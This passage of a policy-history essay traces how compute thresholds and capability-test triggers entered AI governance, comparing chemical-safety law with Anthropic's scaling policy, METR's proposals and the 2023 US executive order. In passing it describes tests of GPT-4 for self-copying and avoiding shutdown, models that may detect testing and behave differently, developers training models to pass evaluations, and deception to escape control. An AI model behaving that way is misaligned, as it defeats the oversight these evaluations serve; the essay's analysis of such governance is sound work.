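Marshall's figures for chlorine show why a toxicity test isn't enough to set a limit. In theory, a tonne of chlorine is enough to kill 3.5 million people. In the German gas attack at Ypres in 1915, where conditions favoured the attackers, a tonne killed about 30. In industrial accidents, the average was about one death for every three tonnes. A chemical can poison people only if it reaches them, which a solid won't do if it stays in its drum.

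Under Article 4 of Seveso III, a member state can ask the Commission to assess whether a substance that a test would class as dangerous could in practice cause a major accident. The Commission considers the substance's physical form, how it would spread and how companies package it, in both normal and foreseeable abnormal conditions. If a major accident is impossible in practice, the Commission can propose an amendment to exclude the substance from the directive. The Parliament and Council must then pass the amendment, so the process is not quick.

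### The American programme levels

American regulators also begin with a quantity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety standard in 1992. It applies to a process with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine, for example, or 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. The employer must then have a team analyse what could go wrong and deal promptly with the team's findings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects people outside the plant, issued its Risk Management Program in 1996.

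The EPA worked out its limits for toxic substances from laboratory data. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* explains the method, which Canadian officials proposed to borrow. The EPA ranked each substance by a simple ratio:

ranking factor = IDLH / V

The IDLH is the highest concentration in air from which a person could escape within 30 minutes without lasting harm or symptoms that would hinder the escape. Where no published figure existed, the agency estimated one from animal tests, for instance as a tenth of the concentration that killed half the animals. V, which is 1 for a gas, measures how readily the substance gets into the air. Chlorine's IDLH at the time was about 0.087 milligrams per litre, which put it in the band with a limit of 2,500 pounds (1.13 tonnes). Ammonia's was about 0.35 milligrams per litre,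 which gave it a limit of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

Several people suggested that the EPA adjust each site's limits to reflect its safety equipment and the number of people living nearby. The agency refused, because companies use chlorine and ammonia in too many ways for a national rule to cover them all. It considered some of these factors at the next stage, when it assigned each process to one of three programme levels.

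To find the level, the operator models a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that everything in the largest vessel escapes within ten minutes, in weather that disperses it slowly, and calculates how far a harmful concentration would travel. To qualify for Program 1, the lightest level, a process must have no homes, schools or other public places within that distance. It must also have had no accident in the past five years that killed or injured anyone off site or required an environmental clean-up there, and the operator must have coordinated its emergency plans with local responders.

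A process that doesn't qualify for Program 1 goes into Program 3, the strictest level, if OSHA's standard covers it or if it is in one of ten listed industries. Any other process goes into Program 2. A Program 1 operator has to do little more than report the worst case and the accident record. A Program 2 operator must also review hazards, train staff and maintain equipment to prescribed standards. Program 3 adds a full hazard analysis and a formal procedure for approving changes to the plant, which might have prevented the disaster at Flixborough.

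Two identical tanks of chlorine can therefore bring different duties, since one in an empty desert may qualify for Program 1 and one beside a school can't. This escalation trigger depends on an assessment, but the assessment only decides who gets the lightest duties. Industry codes and OSHA's coverage separate the other two levels. The modelled release partly supports the claim, because it is a calculation from specifications, like a computer's rated performance. But the accident record isn't a calculation, and a serious release disqualifies a plant from Program 1 for five years, whatever the model predicts.

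### REACH and the duty to test

The laws on plants apply to chemicals whose dangers someone has already investigated. Separate rules address uninvestigated chemicals. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1976)433* (1976) proposed requiring manufacturers to study a new substance and notify the authorities before selling it. The EU adopted that requirement in 1979 but exempted tens of thousands of older chemicals. In 2006 it adopted REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, which covers both old and new substances.

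A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. The amount of data increases with the tonnage:

| Tonnes per year | Examples of the data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Genetic damage in bacteria, skin irritation, short-term toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 or more | Effects of repeated doses on animals over 28 days, a screening test for effects on reproduction |
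| 100 or more | Effects of repeated doses over 90 days, effects on development before birth |
| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

The law requires more information about chemicals that companies make in larger amounts, because tonnage is a rough guide to how many people will come into contact with a substance. Companies can sometimes use existing studies or evidence from similar chemicals instead of running new tests. They must get approval from the European Chemicals Agency before running the most demanding animal studies.

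Up to this point REACH resembles the invented AI rule in the opening section, because a quantity triggers a duty to evaluate. But under REACH the results of the evaluation can trigger further duties. At 10 tonnes a year the company must assess the substance's hazards. It must also estimate people's exposure and show how to control the risk, but only if it finds that the substance meets the criteria for certain hazard classes, or that it is toxic, persists in the environment and builds up in living things.

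The consequences can be much more severe for substances that cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction. Authorities can put them on an authorisation list, and after a set date nobody may use them in the EU without permission. Authorities can also restrict a substance, for example by banning it from toys, if they find an unacceptable risk. Neither power depends on a minimum tonnage. Officials exercise judgement before they list or restrict a substance, so a bad test result doesn't automatically lead to a ban. The duty to assess exposure doesn't depend on such a judgement, and it passes the strict test for an escalation trigger.

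### What this does to the first premise

Industrial safety officials used quantities heavily, nearly always to decide which sites or companies to look at first. They then required an assessment, and in several cases the rules specified what would follow from the results. For example, fertiliser that fails a detonation test has a quantity limit at least a hundred times lower than fertiliser that passes. A plant whose worst-case release would reach a school can't be placed in the lightest programme level, and chemicals with certain hazards require an exposure assessment that others don't.

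Seveso III is the most favourable case for the claim because tonnage places an operator in either tier, but even there the tonnage limits often depend on tests. An official who knew these laws could have modelled AI rules on them, using a quantity to decide which developers are covered and an assessment to set their duties. The 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act both start with a compute figure, followed by testing requirements.

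The chemical safety tradition did not supply a way to test an AI model. A toxicologist knows what to look for and follows a standard procedure. A model's results depend on the wording of the question, the tools it can use and the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. Developers can also train it further after the test. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, the testers may have found a limit of the model or only a limit of their own methods. Unlike a chemical, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

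Chemists have faced a milder version of this problem. Wilson thought it daunting to screen every compound that might form in a reactor under fault conditions, and the dioxin at Seveso was such a compound. Seveso III now counts both the dangerous substances in the tanks and those that could foreseeably form if a process goes out of control, though this still depends on someone foreseeing them.

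## How AI safety researchers came to propose both kinds of trigger

Between 2021 and 2024, a small group of people at AI companies, universities and non-profits developed tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. They also argued, with growing precision, that the results should determine what a developer may do next. Some of them were also proposing compute rules at the same time.

### From measuring models to acting on the results

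In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic asked governments to make their own measurements of AI systems and track the results over time. They argued that AI progress kept surprising governments even though researchers routinely published scores that officials could have followed. They also wanted officials to track inputs, including the computing power needed to reach a given ability.

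Most of this was meant to inform governments. For example, if software for attacking networks improved faster than software for defending them, a government could spend more on network defence. Whittlestone and Clark came closest to proposing a trigger when they discussed rules that might limit a system's bias to an agreed level. Officials would have to keep testing such a system, because developers keep updating their products.

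In March 2023 OpenAI reported tests of whether GPT-4 could do something much more alarming: copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, whose evaluation team ran the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as ineffective at all three. The testers could not fine-tune it, and fine-tuning might have brought out more of its abilities. They also never had the version that OpenAI released, which had improved in some of the areas that held earlier versions back.

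Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) explained what such tests should be for. Its 21 authors included Whittlestone, Clark and Christiano, along with staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyberattacks to self-copying, and proposed separate tests of whether a model was inclined to use them. The results would go into risk assessments that "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, release and security. The paper recommended that a sufficiently worrying result delay a training run or stop one under way, and that regulators make clear that nobody may release a model that poses extreme risks.

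The words "or bind" mean that the proposal goes beyond a duty to test. But Shevlane and colleagues did not say which result would be worrying enough. They also warned that if a test has consequences, developers have a reason to train models to pass it, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. They suggested keeping some tests secret.

That September, Alaga and Schuett wrote in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that it was still unclear what a developer should do if a test found a dangerous capability. They proposed that the developer stop training and deploying the model and any similar ones, and that its competitors do the same, until adequate safeguards were in place. In one version of the scheme, the law would require these steps. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett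 left open where that threshold should be.

### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

The first frontier safety policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, came out on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program was at Level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at Level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist.

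A model could reach Level 3 by substantially increasing the risk of a catastrophe compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. It could also reach Level 3 by succeeding at half the tasks on a list of those it would need to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic counted abilities that someone could bring out for less than 1 per cent of the model's training cost, because someone who stole the model could cheaply undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

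Anthropic promised to test for Level 3 every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If Anthropic doubled the operations it used and also found a method that was twice as efficient, effective compute would rise fourfold and the tests would be due, even though the number of operations had only doubled. Anthropic estimated effective compute by tracking the model's performance, for example at predicting text it had not seen before, so even this measure of an input depended partly on a test.

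The tests were meant to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the first warning and the danger. If a warning would first appear at an effective compute of W, the danger begins at 6W. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before W, finds nothing, and tests again at almost 4W. The model has passed the warning point, but its effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching 6W, which leaves some room for training to continue during testing. The calculation assumes that abilities grow fairly steadily with compute. Shevlane and colleagues had pointed out that some abilities appear only at larger scales, which makes them hard to predict from smaller models.

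What happened after a warning depended on Anthropic's security:

- If the Level 3 security measures were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before it continued training.
- If they were not ready, it had to pause training and investigate. It could write a new test if the old one proved too cautious. If the model really was close to Level 3, training could not resume until the measures were in place.
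- If the model had already passed Level 3, Anthropic had to lock down access to it at once, and executives would decide whether to delete it.

Before releasing a Level 3 model, Anthropic also had to have experts try to get help from it in causing a catastrophe, and it could release the model only if they failed. *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's announcement, contrasts this escalation trigger with a mere promise to run the test, which would be an evaluation duty. The increase in compute decided only when Anthropic had to run its tests, and the results decided which safeguards it needed. The policy was voluntary, and the company's board could change it.

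### From one company to the Seoul commitments

ARC's evaluation team, which became a separate non-profit called METR that December, had worked with Anthropic on the policy. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the team published a general version for other companies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It asks a developer to state which test results would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it has, how it will test, whether it will pause if its protections fall short, and how outsiders can check. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a supporter's essay from the same year, called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling".

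METR expected the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only when dangerous capabilities appeared. METR saw the policies as practice for regulation, in which governments would require tests and restrict a model if nothing else could contain the risk. It also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if less careful competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other options, including pushing for regulation. The developer would have to admit openly that this was unsafe.

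British ministers had already taken an interest in responsible scaling. METR cites a speech on the subject by Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's reply to the government, welcomes British support for the idea. In November 2023 Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, which brought the testing of advanced models into government. In May 2024 the institute showed how easily users could get round the safeguards on leading models, as Holden Karnofsky noted in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The institute gave officials their own source of evidence, but no British law made its results a trigger for any consequence.

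The summit in Seoul that same month came closer to one. Sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable and to assess whether their models had crossed them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This spread the if-then structure well beyond the researchers who had designed it. But the companies would choose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they could define them by risk without naming a particular capability. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, and nine of those policies included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

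Karnofsky had helped METR develop the original idea, and his September 2024 paper gave a specific example of the "if". It describes a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in weapons. If a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer must have strong safeguards or not deploy the model.

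The ideal test would be to recruit such people, give half of them the model and see how many succeed. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky suggested laboratory work with a harmless microbe or, more cheaply, sets of questions about biology. Answering the questions is much easier than guiding someone through the real work, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky wanted governments to eventually turn commitments like this into regulation, but thought it was probably too early to prescribe specific ones.

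### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026 in a copy of the policy's history on the Longterm Wiki, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing regardless of what competitors did.

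Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy had linked each dangerous capability to the safeguards Anthropic needed. In the new one, most of that material became industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic itself must publish Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and a Roadmap of safety goals it considers ambitious but achievable. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

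His main reason was that the tests had been inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its Level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR had assumed in its escape clause that a developer could point to an immediate danger. Karnofsky now thinks that models may spend a long time in a "grey zone" where nobody can show either that they are safe or that they are dangerous.

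The next levels also seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by foreign governments. He saw no way to do that in the time available without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Everyone assessing a model knew that finding the relevant capabilities could force the company to stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked them. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the same pressure could affect any escalation trigger if the company it would restrict also runs the test.

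Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was demanding but achievable, and staff across the company knew that its leaders had publicly committed to it.

Karnofsky reports the critics' argument that companies will be tempted to do the wrong thing when the stakes are high, so they should bind themselves in advance. On this view, the first company to abandon its commitment encourages others to lower their standards, and regulators may conclude that none of these promises were serious. Karnofsky replies that no leading company would have paused for long on its own, and that it is better for regulators to know this. He also says the policies were never mainly intended to bring about a voluntary pause. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told the British government in 2023, that the commitment to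 pause was perhaps the most notable feature of its policy. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

The revision shows that evaluation-based triggers are harder to operate for AI models than for fertiliser, though it doesn't change who proposed them first.

### Compute proposals from the same people

Whittlestone and Clark's suggestion that governments track computing came fourteen months before the American chip controls of October 2022. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out how governments could enforce rules on large training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of part of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the saved copies. Governments would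 also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Shavit's main precedent was nuclear arms control. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so international inspectors check how countries use them. He also discussed the chip controls, but hoped monitoring might let governments relax them.

He also combined the two kinds of trigger. In one of his examples, if a developer used reinforcement learning to train a model to write code, and the training took more than a certain number of operations, the developer would not be allowed to train the model beyond a certain score on chosen benchmarks.

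That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They suggested that regulators might initially identify the most advanced models by looking for those trained with a very large amount of computing. Risk assessments, based partly on tests for dangerous capabilities, would then determine whether a developer could release a model freely, with safeguards or not at all. Seven of the paper's 24 authors had also co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and Shavit was another of the 24. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues published a long study of computing power as a tool of AI governance. Shavit mentions their research as under way at the same time as his own.

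The group also had a direct link to export control. *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose proposal used both compute and tests, lists Kevin Wolf as an author. Wolf, a lawyer with long experience of export licensing, had been in charge of export administration at the Commerce Department under President Barack Obama. The paper doesn't specify what he contributed, and its authors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

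These papers show that AI researchers were discussing limits on training compute, rather than on machine speed, well before export officials applied such a limit to model weights in 2025. This complicates the usual account of where compute thresholds came from, because the researchers may have contributed the training compute metric as well as the evaluations.

### Other sources of testing

The fourth premise is true only if nobody else would have made a duty depend on an AI test. Three other groups were already testing software or AI models in 2023.

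Security specialists attack their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's red team tested whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals. Engineers usually use the findings only to decide what to fix, but some security tests have legal consequences. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must choose products that have passed laboratory tests against a government standard, FIPS 140. Those tests check whether a product protects data, a much narrower question than whether a model could help cause a disaster. But they made security officials familiar with the idea that software must pass a test before an agency can use it.

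Fairness researchers had audited AI systems for years. Whittlestone and Clark describe the 2018 Gender Shades project, which found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response, although no rule required it to. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published the differences it found. Like these audits, model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's performance and limits, only provide information.

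Discrimination law went further by attaching a duty to the result of a measurement. Under US guidelines from 1978, if one group passes a hiring test at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, officials generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must justify the test. Someone who knew this rule could have proposed a similar one for AI systems without reading about catastrophic risk, though it would probably have dealt with bias.

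Academic benchmarks had the least connection to legal duties. Researchers compared image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and published the scores. But benchmarks provided much of the method. Shevlane and colleagues present their tests as an extension of existing tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and Shavit's example rule uses benchmark scores as its condition.

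The researchers also cited regulators in other fields. Shevlane and colleagues mentioned safety testing for food, drugs, airliners and cars. Anthropic compared its policy to biosafety levels and to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. Officials were therefore already familiar with the idea that a product must pass a test before its maker can sell it, which weakens the strong version of the claim.

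The weak version has better support. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett reviewed the literature and found one introductory paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, one paper proposing regulation based on such tests, and a few forum posts. They called ARC's plan for scaling policies "an outlier". Anthropic credits ARC's evaluation team with originating the framework. METR credits Christiano with much of the framework's intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with helping to present it. These acknowledgements come from people who worked closely together and might not have noticed similar ideas elsewhere. Anthropic's 2023 policy also cites "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States as an influence, so Anthropic did not attribute the idea to researchers alone.

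## The 2023 US executive order

By the autumn of 2023, AI safety researchers had proposed both compute limits and capability triggers, often in the same papers. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first real test of which an American administration would use. The order described the models of concern by their capabilities, but used the number of computing operations to determine who had to report.

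### The definition and the figures

Section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target, and escaping human control through deception.

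A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities. A month earlier, Anthropic had similarly decided to count abilities that someone who stole the model could bring out cheaply.

On its own, this definition would have been an entry trigger based on capability. But it came with no test and no score, so a company could not have known how high a "high level" was. Section 4.2(b) dealt with that by telling the Secretary of Commerce to set "technical conditions" for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, the duty to report applied to:

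- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines of over 100 gigabits per second.

The model limits are input metrics, and the cluster limit is a rated performance with a network speed attached.

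These figures and the definition did not cover the same models. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion letters of DNA takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula. Its developer would have had to report it, although it has too few parameters for the definition and does only one kind of work. A language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the general limit. If its developer had discovered that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the model would have fitted the definition well, but the developer would still not have had to report it.

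The order's lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data took some account of capability. The drafters guessed how dangerous a model might be from the type of data it was trained on, which a developer knows without running a test.

Section 4.2(c) goes furthest in treating computing power as if it were capability. It told the secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the secretary defined these capabilities, a model was considered to have them, without any test, if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the limit.

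### From the cluster limit to the model limit

The two large figures fit together. A cluster exactly at its limit, running at full rated speed, would reach the limit for a model in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs below the peak rate, and at 40 per cent of peak the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster of this size would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 had about a sixth of that capacity and would have taken six months to perform 10^26 operations, also at 40 per cent of its peak. A company could therefore stay well under the cluster limit and still train a reportable model.

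The order did not specify the bit length of the operations it counted, whereas the chip export rules multiply a chip's speed by bit length. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so on a strict reading 50,000 chips might have been enough to reach the threshold.

### What companies had to report

A company over one of the model limits had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected the training and the weights from attack, and the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.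 The owner of a large cluster only had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The word "any" is important because, as Heim and Koessler point out, the order required companies to report tests but not to run them.

No further duty depended on the results, however alarming they were.

| Part of the order | What it depends on | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | Performance at dangerous tasks, described in words | Entry trigger on paper; the interim figures did its work |
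| Model limits of 10^26 and 10^23 operations | Input metric | Entry trigger |
| Cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second | Rated performance | Entry trigger |
| Red-team results | Tests the company had already run | Reporting duty, just short of an evaluation duty |
| Response to a bad result | Nothing specified | No escalation trigger |

The White House expected tests to matter more later. It told NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate models that might help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. A capability trigger would need all of this, but little of it existed in October 2023.

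The legal basis also helps explain why the drafters stopped at reporting. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. That power doesn't let officials hold back a model that does alarmingly well on a test. The drafters may therefore have left out an escalation trigger more because of the law they were using than because of their professional training.

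### The July 2023 commitments

The clearest influence on the wording is the administration's earlier agreement with AI companies. In July 2023 several leading developers made the voluntary commitments published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text says already includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. This was another entry trigger based on capability, but the commitments gave no method for comparing models' power. The security think tank CNAS (2023) noted that *Frontier AI Regulation*, which two of its staff had co-written, had argued for regulating this category of model. It also warned that the commitments would not cover systems only as capable as GPT-4.

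The companies promised to give particular attention to five subjects in their red-team tests: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Three months later, the order's list of test results included the first four in the same sequence, but narrowed the first to biological weapons and left out societal risks. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the same White House issued both documents. In effect, the order made the companies report on tests they had already promised to run.

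Self-replication is the item most likely to have come from AI safety researchers. The July text refers to "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves", which is close to what the Alignment Research Center had tested in GPT-4 before its release that March, although security specialists have also long dealt with worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The definition also covers models that deceive their overseers, a concern much more typical of AI safety research than of export licensing. AI safety researchers very probably helped decide what companies should test for, even though the order attached no consequence to the results.

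### Where the compute figure came from

Anderljung and colleagues published the figure of 10^26 as an example of a threshold in July 2023, before Biden signed the order. They suggested that a formula could lower the limit over time, using benchmark scores to account for more efficient training methods. They also noted that someone could take an openly released model below the limit and train it further.

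The closest published match came on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic released its scaling policy. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Jeff Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. Alstott worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, and had previously worked on technology at the National Security Council. He proposed security requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He also proposed that owners of large computing clusters report them to the government and check the identity of customers who ran very large computations.

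All of these ideas have counterparts in the order, though the details differ. Alstott's example of a large cluster had more than 10,000 advanced chips. If those chips were H100s, the cluster could perform about 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the order's limit. His testimony contains no separate compute figure for biological models.

The shared figure is also weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Alstott described 10^26 as several times the compute of any earlier AI system. Anyone who wanted a power of ten just above existing models would have reached the same number without reading his testimony or *Frontier AI Regulation*.

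The White House didn't adopt the recommendation that matters most for the historical claim. Alstott wanted independent assessments of advanced models before, during and after training, and a hold on any model found insufficiently safe until its developer had fixed the problems. That would have been an escalation trigger. He cited the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches as a precedent, so his proposal drew on an older safety regime as well as on recent AI research.

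### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's role went beyond public testimony, but how far is disputed. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the main accusation in a 2024 letter to RAND. He wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order, especially in section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. He cited a Politico report that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts. He also wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged helping the White House with the order a few days before Biden signed it.

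According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Nobody in this exchange denied that RAND had helped. The dispute, which only the drafts could resolve, was over whether RAND had advised on the text or written much of it.

Cruz was hostile to the order, which his letter presents as part of a campaign to censor Americans. He also overstated the textual evidence by claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order omitted the independent assessments and the hold on unsafe models, and it required companies to describe their security measures but not to have any. VentureBeat also reported RAND's influence, but it was summarising the same Politico article, so its report is not independent confirmation.

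Critics also pointed to RAND's funding. According to VentureBeat, RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The foundation's grant page, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, lists $10.5 million of its support as an October 2023 gift to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Biden signed the order that month, but the timing is not evidence of who wrote it. Matheny had held similar views for some time. In March, he told senators in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023) that the government should consider tracking where high-performance AI hardware went and what people used it for, though he gave no compute figure.

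### The officials behind the chip controls

Some of the same people also worked on export controls. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely at the time. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

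The newspaper presented these ties as a possible conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy's main funder had also invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had strictly followed the law and ethics rules, and that he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none. It conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its documents link Buchanan to Biden's AI policy in general but don't show that he wrote any particular clause of the order.

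The cluster limit looks like it was written by someone who knew the 2022 chip controls. Both combined a performance limit with a limit on the speed of data exchange, though the cluster limit applied them to whole clusters rather than to chips. But an engineer who understood AI training could have combined the two without knowing the chip controls, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

These careers are hard to sort into two traditions. Matheny had directed an intelligence research agency and served on the National Security Council, and when Biden signed the order he was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic, a post he left that December. Alstott had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the same intelligence agency. A defender of the historical claim could fairly call both of them AI safety researchers, and a critic could just as fairly call them security officials. The counterfactual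 is about what the officials would have written without the researchers, but in this case they were partly the same people. The order they helped to shape included a definition based on capability, but in practice it applied a compute limit.

### The proposed reporting rule and the revocation

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. The bureau already had a system for this because it also surveys industries that supply the military. In September, it published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposing regular reporting.

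A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. As in the order, the questions had to cover security, ownership of the weights and red-team results.

The proposed rule repeats the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but companies would have had to notify the bureau of "any AI model training run" above the compute limit, whether or not the model met that definition. That would have included a run to train a weather forecasting model.

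The six-month notice would have been hard to combine with a capability trigger, because a developer can estimate the number of operations in a planned training run but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Export officials therefore had a practical reason to prefer a compute threshold here, regardless of what they were used to.

The bureau raised the network speed in the cluster limit from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It also told owners to calculate the peak rate "without sparsity", which means leaving out the gain from a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed. It left models trained mainly on biological data for a separate survey. The order had allowed the secretary to choose new technical conditions, which could presumably have included a test score, but more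 than ten months later the bureau was still proposing to use 10^26.

When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule set no such standards. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

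The general limit may never have applied to a finished model. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 operations by July 2024, although one biological model had probably passed the lower limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* identified none above the general limit as of February 2025. The drafters had intended the limit to apply to future models, and one would probably have passed it soon, because the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 would have passed 10^26 about eight months after the original.

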